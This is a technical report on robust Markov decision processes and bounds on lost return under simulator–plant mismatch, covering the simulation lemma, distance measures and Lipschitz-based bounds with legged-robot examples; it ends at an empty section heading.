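# Robust Markov decision processes and performance bounds under model mismatch

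## Policies, simulators and plants: the basic terms

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a system that responds partly at random. Computing good decisions from it requires the probabilities that the system moves from one state to another. These come from data, measurement or a simulator, so they are rarely exactly right. Performance bounds under model mismatch put a limit on how much reward a decision rule can lose on a real system that differs from the model. Robust Markov decision processes, an active field since the mid-2000s, replace the single model with a set of models, and the goal is to find the rule with the highest worst-case reward across that set. Control engineers have studied the same problem for longer, with their own mathematics.

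Errors in a simulator can make a controller trained there fail on a real robot. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in a simulator to control the walking of Bolt, a light two-legged robot with three motors per leg, pointed feet and no arms. They then ran the same network on the real robot. They varied many properties of the simulated robot during training and found two indispensable. Without accurate joint friction in the simulator, the real robot collapsed as soon as they switched the controller on. They also had to simulate the delay between a command and the motor's response to get smooth, stable motion.

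The physical robot here is the plant, the real system under control, and nobody knows its exact dynamics. The simulator is the nominal model, the designer's single best guess at the plant. Model mismatch is any difference between the simulator's dynamics and the plant's.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five components. The states describe the situation at each step. For Bolt, these include the velocity the operator requests, the tilt and rotation of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, and the previous actions. The actions are six target angles, one per joint. The network sends them 50 times a second to a much faster low-level controller, which tracks them. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and they depend on friction, mass and motor behaviour. The reward r(s, a) scores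 each step, and Bolt's is highest when the robot moves at exactly the requested speed. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay.

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Delay violates this assumption. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured 76 milliseconds between command and response in the motors of the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 four-legged robot. At 50 decisions a second, that is almost four steps, so the robot's next position depends on commands it has received but not yet carried out. Adding these pending actions to the state restores the Markov property. For a delay of k steps, the state becomes (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, …, aₜ₋ₖ). If the simulator's state omits them, then in general no choice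 of transition probabilities will reproduce the robot's behaviour. Engineers call this unmodelled dynamics. A wrong friction coefficient is a milder fault because it changes the transition probabilities but not the set of states.

A policy π is a rule that chooses actions, either from the current state alone or from the whole history; a control engineer would call it a controller. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

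J(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the return as a function of both the policy and the transition probabilities. This report does the same because most of the questions below involve fixing one of the two and changing the other. Below, P̂ denotes the nominal model and P denotes the plant.

The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the time scale over which future rewards still matter. Weddington and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 decisions a second. With that γ, a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away has less than one per cent. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can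 exceed 1/(1−γ).

The value function V(s) is the return of a policy that starts in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which in words runs: the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the system goes next. For a policy that picks action π(s) in state s,

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

This turns an infinite sum over time into one equation per state. Replacing π(s) with the action that makes the right-hand side largest gives the equation for the best possible policy. For a single known model with finitely many states and actions, there is always a best policy that needs no memory or randomness. However, an error in P enters the equation at every state, and each V(s′) on the right already contains the errors of later steps.

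A toy example with a three-state robot, adapted from Grand-Clément, illustrates the Bellman equation. From the ready state, the robot takes a stride and either lands well, for a reward of 1, or stumbles, for a reward of 0. It then returns to the ready state. If q is the probability of landing well, the Bellman equation for the ready state reduces to V = γq + γ²V, so V = γq/(1−γ²). With γ = 0.9, the return is about 4.74q.

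### Three quantities that share a name

Suppose the toy robot can choose a long stride or a short one. The long stride lands well with probability p and the short one with probability 1 − p, where p depends on joint friction. In the simulator, p is 0.6, so the best policy in the simulator is the long stride, with a return of 2.8. On the plant, the friction is different and p is 0.3.

A policy's performance gap is the absolute difference between its return in the simulator and its return on the plant, |J(π, P̂) − J(π, P)|. The long stride earns 2.8 in the simulator and 1.4 on the plant, so its performance gap is 1.4. This is the term used in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which reserves "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. Earlier work, such as *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), uses "reality gap" for the difference in performance.

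A different quantity, the suboptimality of the policy on the plant, measures how much the designer loses by optimising in the wrong model. It is J(π*, P) − J(π̂, P), where π* is the best policy for the plant and π̂ the best for the simulator. Here π* is the short stride, which earns 3.3 on the plant, while π̂ earns 1.4, so the loss is 3.3 − 1.4 = 1.9. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) prove bounds on a difference of this kind, measured against the plant's best policy, and call it the "sim-to-real gap".

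A policy can have a performance gap without being suboptimal. If the plant's p had been 0.7, the long stride would have earned 3.3 there against 2.8 in the simulator, a gap of 0.5 in the designer's favour, and it would also have been the plant's best policy. Real robots sometimes outperform their simulations. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot, the Minitaur, that trotted at 0.50 metres a second in simulation and 0.60 on the floor, although its gallop slowed from 1.34 to 1.18.

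Bounds on the performance gaps of π* and π̂ also give a bound on the suboptimality, but the converse does not hold. Moving π* from the plant to the simulator lowers its return by at most its performance gap. Replacing π* with π̂ in the simulator cannot lower the return, because π̂ is the best policy there. Moving π̂ back to the plant lowers the return by at most the performance gap of π̂. The suboptimality is therefore at most the sum of the two gaps.

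The remaining quantity is a floor, the worst-case return of a policy. It is the minimum of J(π, P′) over all models P′ in an uncertainty set, the collection of models against which a guarantee is meant to hold. A robust policy makes that minimum as large as possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent, by convention called "nature", picks the transition probabilities. Suppose the designer knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Over that range, the worst return is 0.9 for the long stride and 1.4 for the short stride. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose each stride lands well half the time whatever p is, so it earns 2.4 in every model. Here the coin toss is the robust policy. It beats the long stride on this plant (2.4 against 1.4) but does worse in the simulator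 (2.4 against 2.8). The floor holds only under containment, the assumption that the plant lies inside the set. At p = 0.1, outside the set, the long stride would earn 0.5, which is below its floor of 0.9.

None of the three is easy to measure on hardware. Tan and colleagues estimated the performance gap by training 100 controllers in each experimental condition, picking the three with the highest simulated return and running each three times on the robot. Nine runs is a small sample, and selecting on simulated return tends to favour controllers whose simulated return is too high. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* studies a related effect called "simulation optimisation bias": when a designer optimises against a finite sample of simulated plants, the best score on that sample is expected to overstate what is achievable across all of them. According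 to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), this bias is always positive. The review also reports a hypothesis that transfer fails because the best solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena the simulator reproduces poorly.

Sometimes the plant's side of the comparison cannot be measured. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, could not compute their reward on a real four-legged robot because it required body velocity and foot contacts, which the robot could not sense. Instead, they gave the robot constant speed commands for four seconds and measured by hand where it ended up. Suboptimality is even harder to measure because it is defined relative to the plant's best policy, which is unknown.

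### Three distances between models

Bounds on these quantities start from a measure of how far P̂ is from P. For a given state and action, each model gives a probability distribution over next states, and three distances between distributions are used throughout the theory.

Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any single event. Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), is the average under P of the log-ratio of the probabilities. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

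Suppose a controller commands a knee to a certain angle. In the table, KL runs from plant to nominal model.

| | On target | 1° short | 10° short | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Plant with slight friction error | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.157 | 0.2° |
| Plant with sticking joint | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.157 | 2.0° |

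On either plant, a fifth of the probability has moved away from "on target". Total variation and KL do not depend on where it went, so each has the same value for a joint that stops one degree short as for one that sticks ten degrees short. Wasserstein distance is ten times larger for the sticking joint. The measures differ most for simulators without randomness. If the simulated knee always stops at 30.0° and the real one always at 30.1°, total variation takes its maximum value of 1 and KL is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is a tenth of a degree. Twice the square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence (for either plant above, 0.08 against 0.157), so a bound on KL always gives a bound on total variation.

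Roboticists already use Wasserstein distance to tune simulators. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, used it with a second statistical measure to fit joint friction and motor limits for a commercial four-legged robot. Dao and Fern used it alone, one joint at a time. Calculating it in one dimension only requires sorting the simulated and real readings separately and comparing the two lists in order. In a test between two simulators with heavy torque noise and timing errors, this method recovered friction and inertia parameters with an average error of 18.7 per cent, against 86.3 per cent for comparing the same joint readings moment by moment.

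To compute their distance, however, they pool all the readings from a run and compare the two pools. This shows whether the robots behave alike under one policy, but the theory needs a distance between the distributions of the next state after a particular state and action. Two models can agree on the pooled readings and still respond differently to an action that this policy never takes, and a newly optimised policy may well take it. The distances at different states can also be combined in different ways. Aljalbout and colleagues average over the states and actions that occur on the real system, whereas many guarantees take the largest distance anywhere.

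### The control engineer's words

Control engineers describe the same situation as a loop. Feedback means that the controller measures the plant and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A controller that follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever the plant does is running open-loop. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller did not choose, such as a shove or a bump in the floor. Tan and colleagues trained the Minitaur with simulated shoves of 130 to 220 newtons, each lasting 0.06 seconds. Stability means, roughly, that the effects of a small disturbance stay small or, in a stronger sense, die away. For a walking robot, that means returning to its regular gait after a nudge.

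Model mismatch can be more dangerous than a disturbance because it changes the feedback loop itself. In a stable linear system, a bounded push produces a bounded response. An additional delay can make the loop unstable, since each correction is based on an error that has already changed. Tan and colleagues measured a latency of 15 to 19 milliseconds between the Minitaur's main controller and its motors, while their original simulator had none. Policies trained without this latency often began to oscillate on the real robot, then diverged and failed. A loop's stability margin is the amount of delay or other error it can tolerate before becoming unstable, and control engineers calculate it directly.

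A policy can earn a good return without being stable. With an effective horizon of two seconds, a gait that reliably ends in a fall after ten seconds can score almost as well as one that never falls. A robot that stands still may be perfectly stable yet earn a poor return.

Researchers disagree about what to do with a plant that they cannot model exactly. Some keep the policy that is best for the nominal model and compute how much performance it could lose because of the model's error. Others design for the worst case, either by maximising the worst return over an uncertainty set or by guaranteeing stability and safe operation for every plant in such a set. Others guarantee only that a new policy will do no worse than the baseline controller, the one already in use. Many robotics practitioners train one policy across many randomly varied simulators and rely on the variation to cover the plant.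 Online adaptation leaves part of the decision until the plant is running, then adjusts the control action based on how the plant responds.

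## Bounding the lost return from one-step model error: the simulation lemma

Given a bound on the nominal model's error in a single step, the simulation lemma lets a designer calculate how much return the policy that is best for that model could lose on the plant. The lemma does not require smooth plant dynamics or knowledge of which way the model errs. It holds for every policy at once, including one that an optimiser picked because it scored well in the model.

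The lemma uses two numbers. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between simulator and plant in the expected reward for any state and action. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between their next-state distributions. That is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. (How an engineer might measure ε_T on a plant is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy and every starting state

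|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

where V is the policy's value on the plant and V̂ its value in the simulator.

The simulator and the plant must have the same states and actions, which rules out a simulator whose state omits delayed commands.

### Origin and proof

The lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm was designed to learn to act well in an unknown Markov decision process after a reasonable number of steps. It builds a partial model from the states it has visited often and plans in that model, so they had to show that planning in a slightly wrong model loses only a limited amount of return. They required every transition probability to be nearly right and compared the two models path by path, setting aside paths that cross a very unlikely transition. The more states there were, the more accurate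 the model had to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recount that later work replaced this condition with one on the L1 error, which removed the number of states from the bound.

The modern proof takes a few lines. Write the Bellman equation for the same policy in each model, subtract one from the other, and add and subtract γ Σ P̂ V. With every term taken at state s and action π(s), and sums running over next states,

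V(s) − V̂(s) = (r − r̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V + γ Σ P̂ (V − V̂).

The reward difference r − r̂ is at most ε_R. The sum containing V − V̂ averages the value differences at the next states, so it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value difference at any state.

That leaves the sum containing P − P̂, which holds the transition error. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Because both sets of probabilities add up to one, subtracting the midpoint 1/(2(1−γ)) from every value leaves this sum unchanged, and afterwards no value exceeds 1/(2(1−γ)) in size. The sum is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). Altogether,

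Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

The horizon 1/(1−γ) is squared in the transition-error term for two reasons. A wrong transition can put the system in a state with a worse future, and that future is worth up to 1/(1−γ). The error can also recur at every step, and about 1/(1−γ) steps matter. A reward error affects only the reward at that step, so its term has a single factor of 1/(1−γ).

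The bound splits the same way for an undiscounted task of exactly H steps, where it becomes Hε_R + H(H−1)ε_T/4. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust a learned simulator, gives an example in which the loss matches the transition term for small errors. If only the final state earns a score, between 0 and 1, the return at stake does not grow with H. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the loss in this case by a term that grows in proportion to H up to a maximum of 1, plus the error in scoring the final state.

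Other papers relax the remaining conditions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that use the whole history. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024) proves weighted versions of such bounds for unbounded costs, such as a squared tracking error.

### Counting each divergence once

The classical bound can exceed the largest possible loss. With γ = 0.99, no return can be higher than 100, yet an ε_T of 0.04 gives a bound of 198. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to the recursion, which counts another ε_T of misplaced probability at every step, even when less than that remains to be misplaced.

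They fix this by tracking the overlap between the two models, meaning the probability on which the models agree. For a single step the overlap is at least 1 − ε_T/2. Suppose the simulator and the plant start in the same state and run side by side with shared random draws. While they are in the same state, the chance that the next step separates them is at most ε_T/2. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With ε_T = 0.02, the overlap is at least 37 per cent after 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200. In the older calculation, the bound on the L1 distance grows by 0.02 a step, so it reaches 2, the largest possible L1 distance, at step 100 and 4 at step 200.

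Now assume the worst about everything outside the overlap: one model earns a reward of 1 there at every step and the other earns nothing. With ε_R = 0, the loss is at most the sum over t of γᵗ[1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ]. The classical bound is the same sum with tε_T/2 in place of the bracket. Including reward error, Lobel and Parr obtain

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

This bound is the best possible given only ε_R and ε_T, because a two-state example attains it. Suppose a robot in simulation earns 1 at every step and never falls. On the plant, it earns 1 − ε_R per step while upright, falls with probability ε_T/2 at each step, and earns nothing after falling. The difference between the two returns equals the bound. When ε_R is zero, the risk of falling acts as a second discount. With γ = 0.99 and a one per cent chance of falling at each step, the return on the plant is the same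 as for a robot that never falls and has γ = 0.9801, so the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 50.

The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, with a maximum return of 100. The last two rows use the simulated knee from the previous section and assume that its error is the largest anywhere.

| Transition error | ε_T | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models part once in 1,000 steps | 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
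| Models part once in 100 steps | 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| Knee with slight friction error | 0.4 | 1,980 | 95.2 |
| Knee that always stops at 30.1° instead of 30.0° | 2 | 9,900 | 99 |

For small errors the two bounds nearly agree, because the classical bound is the linear approximation to the tight one near zero error. The improvement matters most where the classical bound is uninformative, but there the tight bound is often still too large to be useful. In the last row it guarantees only the first reward, even though the knee is off by just a tenth of a degree. The next section covers bounds based on Wasserstein distance, which address this problem.

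The classical form is still used. *CyberWorld* (2026), which trains defenders of computer networks in a learned simulator, relies on a squared-horizon bound of this kind.

### Fast controllers

Dividing both bounds by the maximum return makes the role of the horizon easier to see. Let x = γε_T/(2(1−γ)), which is roughly the number of times the two models' transitions would differ within one effective horizon. With ε_R = 0, the classical bound limits the loss to a fraction x of the maximum return, and the tight bound limits it to x/(1+x). To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return under the tight bound, x must be at most 1/9.

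At 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, an ε_T of 0.02 means the model's trajectory parts from the real one about once per two-second effective horizon, so x is about 1 and half the return is at risk. If the engineer raises the rate to 200 decisions a second and keeps the two-second horizon, γ becomes 0.9975. If ε_T stays at 0.02, the share at risk rises to 80 per cent.

How ε_T changes with the step length depends on the kind of mismatch. If the mismatch is a sudden event such as a slip, with a fixed chance per second, the event is a quarter as likely in a step a quarter as long. ε_T then falls fourfold, and the share at risk stays near a half. If the mismatch is a steady drift hidden in random jitter, the shorter step reduces the drift to a quarter but the jitter only to a half. ε_T then only about halves, so x doubles and the share at risk rises to two thirds, although the robot has not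 changed. KL divergence avoids this problem because it falls fourfold in the same case and its contributions add up over the steps.

Researchers who learn their simulators from data often avoid long simulated runs. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) gives the squared horizon as the reason some methods run the learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. Over ten undiscounted steps, an ε_T of 0.02 puts at most 0.45 of a possible return of 10 at risk. Designers who train a controller entirely in simulation can't limit the error this way, because they need the simulator to be accurate over the whole task.

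### The cost of planning in the wrong model

The bounds so far concern the performance gap of a single policy. As the previous section showed, the suboptimality of the simulator's best policy is at most the sum of that policy's gap and the gap of the plant's best policy. The simulation lemma gives the same bound for both gaps, so the suboptimality is at most twice that bound. For γ = 0.99, this limit is 18.0 out of 100 when ε_T = 0.002, but 99.5 when ε_T = 0.02, which guarantees almost nothing.

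The factor of two is tight. *Dual-Frontier* shows this with a single choice between two actions whose true rewards are 2β and 0. The simulator gives both a reward of β, so its error is β for each, but a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the worse action loses 2β.

Transition errors can also bring the loss close to its limit. Suppose two gaits both fall with probability 0.01 per step in the simulator, but on the plant one never falls and the other falls with probability 0.02. The transition error is 0.02 for each gait. The gaits have equal value in the simulator, but choosing the wrong one loses 66 of a possible 100 on the plant. When all the fall probabilities are ten times smaller, the loss is 16.5, close to the limit of 18.0.

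These losses arise because the candidates' values are too close for the simulator to rank reliably. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* points out that if the best candidate beats the runner-up on the plant by more than twice the value error, the simulator will rank it first and the designer loses nothing. So a designer with a poor simulator can still choose correctly between a gait that works and one that plainly does not.

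Some simulator errors also have no effect on the choice of policy. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds the loss of the simulator's best policy in terms of how well the simulator predicts one quantity, the plant's optimal value at the next state. The simulator can therefore predict one next state in place of another without affecting the bound, as long as the two have equal optimal value.

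### Counting only the errors a policy meets

The uniform bound charges a policy for the worst error anywhere, at every step, with the whole future at stake. An exact formula charges it only for errors it actually meets. When the rewards agree,

J(π, P) − J(π, P̂) = γ Σ d(s, a) Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′),

where the outer sum runs over states and actions, the inner one over next states, and d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s on the plant. These visits add up to 1/(1−γ). Chen and colleagues derive the mirror image of the formula, which counts visits in the simulator and uses values from the plant. It is common enough that Jamieson, in lecture slides for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, calls a version of it the simulation lemma.

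The formula can give a far smaller number than the uniform bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02 again, if the robot usually recovers from a stumble, so the values of the possible next states differ by at most 5, each visit contributes at most 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The total loss is then at most about 5, compared with 49.7. If the simulator is wrong only about a slippery patch that accounts for a tenth of the visits, the loss is at most about 0.5. The formula also lets errors that make the simulator underestimate the return cancel errors that make it overestimate the return, which the uniform bound ignores.

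A simulator can be very inaccurate without causing any loss of return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next image very poorly, but every policy has the same return in it as in the real environment.

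The formula uses the policy's visits on the plant, which nobody has observed before deployment. The mirror-image formula takes its visits from the simulator, but its values come from the plant. The designer therefore has to assume something about either the plant visits or the plant values. Assuming that the policy will stay where the simulator is accurate is a poor choice for an optimised policy. Dann and colleagues describe how a strong optimiser finds small inaccuracies in a simulator and exploits them for an artificially high score. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about a single transition that such a policy visits repeatedly.

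One remedy is a condition on the data used to check the simulator. Dann and colleagues assume a constant κ such that, for every policy of interest, the expected discounted visits to any state and action are at most κ times its probability in the data. The performance gap of every such policy is then at most κ times γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation error on the data. The bound still depends on the squared horizon, because κ is itself at least 1/(1−γ). This follows because the discounted visits sum to 1/(1−γ) and the data's probabilities sum to 1. If a policy of interest reaches a state that is missing from the data, no finite κ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

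They also propose looking for the missing states by training a second policy on the plant, with the simulator's one-step error as its reward. Under a smoothness condition on the value function, every other policy's performance gap is at most a constant times the best return this second policy could achieve. In their continuous control experiments, simulators trained with this approach had 1.5 to 2.2 times less prediction error in the regions that mattered. On a physical robot, however, the method means deliberately putting the robot in conditions where the simulator fails, including some falls.

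Luo and colleagues present another version, which replaces the largest model error with the average KL divergence on the data and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. This avoids the maximum over all states and actions, which they note is hard to assess in practice. But the constants are so large that, for γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the penalty alone exceeds the maximum return unless the KL divergence between the two policies stays below about 0.0000125 in every state. A newly optimised policy will rarely be that close to the old one, so the result is more useful for explaining what goes wrong than for guaranteeing performance.

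### Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

When the simulator's errors come from limited data, a longer horizon can be much less harmful. Chen and colleagues consider a model built by sampling the next state N times from each state. A direct analysis requires N to grow as 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) to estimate a policy's value to within ε. A sharper analysis reduces this to 1/((1−γ)³ε²), which is 100 times smaller when γ = 0.99.

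The reason resembles the overlap argument. The direct analysis allows the value of the next state to have the largest possible variance at every step. But the discounted sum of these variances along a run cannot exceed a constant times 1/(1−γ)², so the variance cannot be at its maximum throughout. The number of samples needed per state hardly depends on the number of states, and the estimated value can be accurate even when most of the estimated transition probabilities are not. The argument depends on sampling errors being random and largely averaging out. A wrong friction coefficient pushes every step in the same direction, so the argument does not improve the bound for that error.

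For some problems the dependence on the horizon disappears altogether. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, fit a model to K recorded runs by maximum likelihood, which favours the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They keep every candidate that fits nearly as well and choose the policy with the best worst-case return among them. With high probability, its shortfall against any comparison policy is at most of the order of

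√(C · Var · L / K) + C · L / K,

where C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, Var is the variance of that policy's total reward, and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate models divided by the permitted failure probability. The length of a run does not appear. A bound that scales with the variance of the return in this way is called second-order. If the comparison policy always earns the same total, Var is zero and the shortfall falls as 1/K instead of 1/√K.

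This is consistent with the two-state example, in which a longer horizon makes things worse. Suppose the plant has a small chance of a fall at each step and the fitted model has none. If K runs of H steps contain no fall, the chance per step is probably at most about 1/(KH). The chance of a fall over another H steps is then at most about 1/K, whatever H is. Longer runs allow more errors, but they also provide more data about the same probabilities.

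The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Wang and colleagues require the total reward of a run to lie between 0 and 1, so lengthening the task does not raise the maximum return. The transition probabilities must not change over time, or the extra steps would not provide data about the same probabilities. The true plant must be among the candidate models, and the data must cover the comparison policy. Wang and colleagues also state that their algorithms are not computationally tractable.

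More recent work keeps some of these restrictions. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) assumes non-negative rewards that total at most one per run, while *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves variance-dependent bounds for tasks with no fixed end. Both concern regret, the total reward an algorithm gives up while learning. None of these results help a designer whose simulator cannot represent the plant. If the simulator models a flexible leg as rigid, some error will remain no matter how many runs the robot records, and that error still compounds over the horizon.

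In control engineering, the loss for linear systems with quadratic costs is second-order in another sense, in that it is proportional to the square of the model error once that error is small. According to the tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a controller designed as if the estimated model were exact has a suboptimality that falls at least as fast as 1/N in the number of data points, up to logarithmic factors. The errors in the model's coefficients typically fall only as 1/√N. The cost is flat around the best controller, so a slightly wrong controller is almost as good. The two gaits above have no such flat region, because a tiny change in the simulator can switch the planner from one to the other.

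## Bounding the loss for continuous physical states: Wasserstein distance and Lipschitz constants

The simulation lemma can fail to give a useful guarantee for an almost perfect simulator without randomness, as with the knee that always stops at 30.1° instead of 30.0°. Adding randomness may not help. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) describes a plant that moves its state up or down by c₁ with equal probability, and a simulator that does the same with c₂. Their next states from a given start never coincide unless c₁ = c₂, so total variation is again 1 and KL is again infinite. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, which is small when the simulator is good.

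A bound based on Wasserstein distance requires that nearby states lead to nearby futures, an assumption the simulation lemma does not need. If two copies of a system start a distance d apart and receive the same action, they are at most Kd apart one step later, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

To model randomness, Asadi and colleagues treat each step as a random draw from a collection of deterministic functions, with probabilities that depend on the action but not on the state. They call the collection a Lipschitz model class if every function in it has a Lipschitz constant no larger than some finite K. Their example is a robot on a grid that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If an obstacle stops one of two neighbouring robots but not the other, the distance between them grows from 1 to 2, so K = 2.

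### How a one-step error grows

Let Δ be the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulator's and the plant's next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Let δ(n) be the Wasserstein distance between their state distributions after both have run from the same start with the same n actions.

To bound δ(n), imagine a mixed run that follows the plant for n − 1 steps and the simulator for the last one. The pure simulator run and the mixed run enter the last step δ(n−1) apart and both pass through the simulator, so they leave at most Kδ(n−1) apart. The mixed run and the plant run enter the last step with the same distribution, so they leave at most Δ apart. By the triangle inequality,

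δ(n) ≤ Kδ(n−1) + Δ, and therefore δ(n) ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Here K is the simulator's Lipschitz constant. A mixed run that uses the simulator first and the plant last gives the same bound with the plant's constant, so K can be the smaller of the two. *ATLAS* (2026) proves the same geometric-sum bound for learned simulators that predict a compressed representation of the state.

Suppose the simulator misplaces a robot by 1 mm at each step. After 100 steps the error is at most 2 cm if K = 0.95, 10 cm if K = 1, and 2.6 m if K = 1.05. With K = 0.95 it stays below 2 cm no matter how long the run is, because the sum never exceeds 1/(1−K). The bound is tight, since the error equals it at every step if the plant multiplies its state by K and the simulator does the same but adds Δ.

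### From state error to lost return

Suppose the reward depends only on the state and has Lipschitz constant K_R. A standard result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, implies that the averages of such a function under two distributions differ by at most K_R times their Wasserstein distance. The expected rewards at step n therefore differ by at most K_R δ(n), and adding up the discounted differences gives

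|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ K_R Δ Σ γⁿ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) = γK_RΔ / ((1−γ)(1−γK)).

The sum contains powers of γK, so it converges only if γK < 1, the condition Luo and colleagues give when they restate the theorem. At K = 1, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. For K well below 1, it grows only linearly with the horizon.

The same formula also follows from the Lipschitz constant of the value function, which is at most K_R/(1−γK) if γK < 1. Each one-step error of size Δ adds at most γΔ times that constant to the loss, and discounting makes the effective number of steps about 1/(1−γ). *Dual-Frontier* uses this argument for tasks of fixed length, with one-step errors averaged over the states a policy visits. It also notes that a small distance between states does not bound the difference in return if the value function is discontinuous.

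The table continues the 1 mm example with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 that change by at most 1 per metre.

| K | Largest error after 100 steps | Largest loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 cm | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10 cm | 9.9 |
| 1.05 | 2.6 m | 54 |

For the same simulator, the simulation lemma bounds the loss at 99. The formula gives no finite value in the last row because γK is 1.04. The 54 comes from the sum instead, with each step's reward difference capped at its maximum of 1.

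At 50 decisions a second, γK < 1 lets differences grow by at most 65 per cent a second. A one-metre pole, balanced upright with its weight at the top, exceeds this limit. Once it starts to fall, its distance from vertical grows by about 6 per cent every 20 milliseconds, or more than twentyfold in a second.

When the condition fails, the value function can become infinitely steep even though the reward and the dynamics are both Lipschitz. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, construct a system whose state x doubles at each step until it reaches 1. In one version, with γ = 0.71, the value of state x is √x. If a simulator puts the next state at 0.0001 instead of 0, the error in its value is 0.01, a hundred times the error in the state. The loss still vanishes as the simulator improves, but only in proportion to the square root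 of the error. They also prove that the Lipschitz constant becomes finite again when the policy is planned for the worst distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the simulator's. This reduces performance, as a later section explains.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that value functions in control are usually Lipschitz. When a robot is barely stable, a small push on its leg can determine whether it falls and loses many future rewards. Dann and colleagues nevertheless assume a single Lipschitz constant for the value functions of all policies when they prove a Wasserstein version of their guarantee.

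Wasserstein distance is also useful only if nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues tested this on 100,000 randomly generated ten-state systems, each paired with a random model. When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar values, Wasserstein distance predicted the value error better than total variation or KL did. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage.

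### Feedback changes the constant

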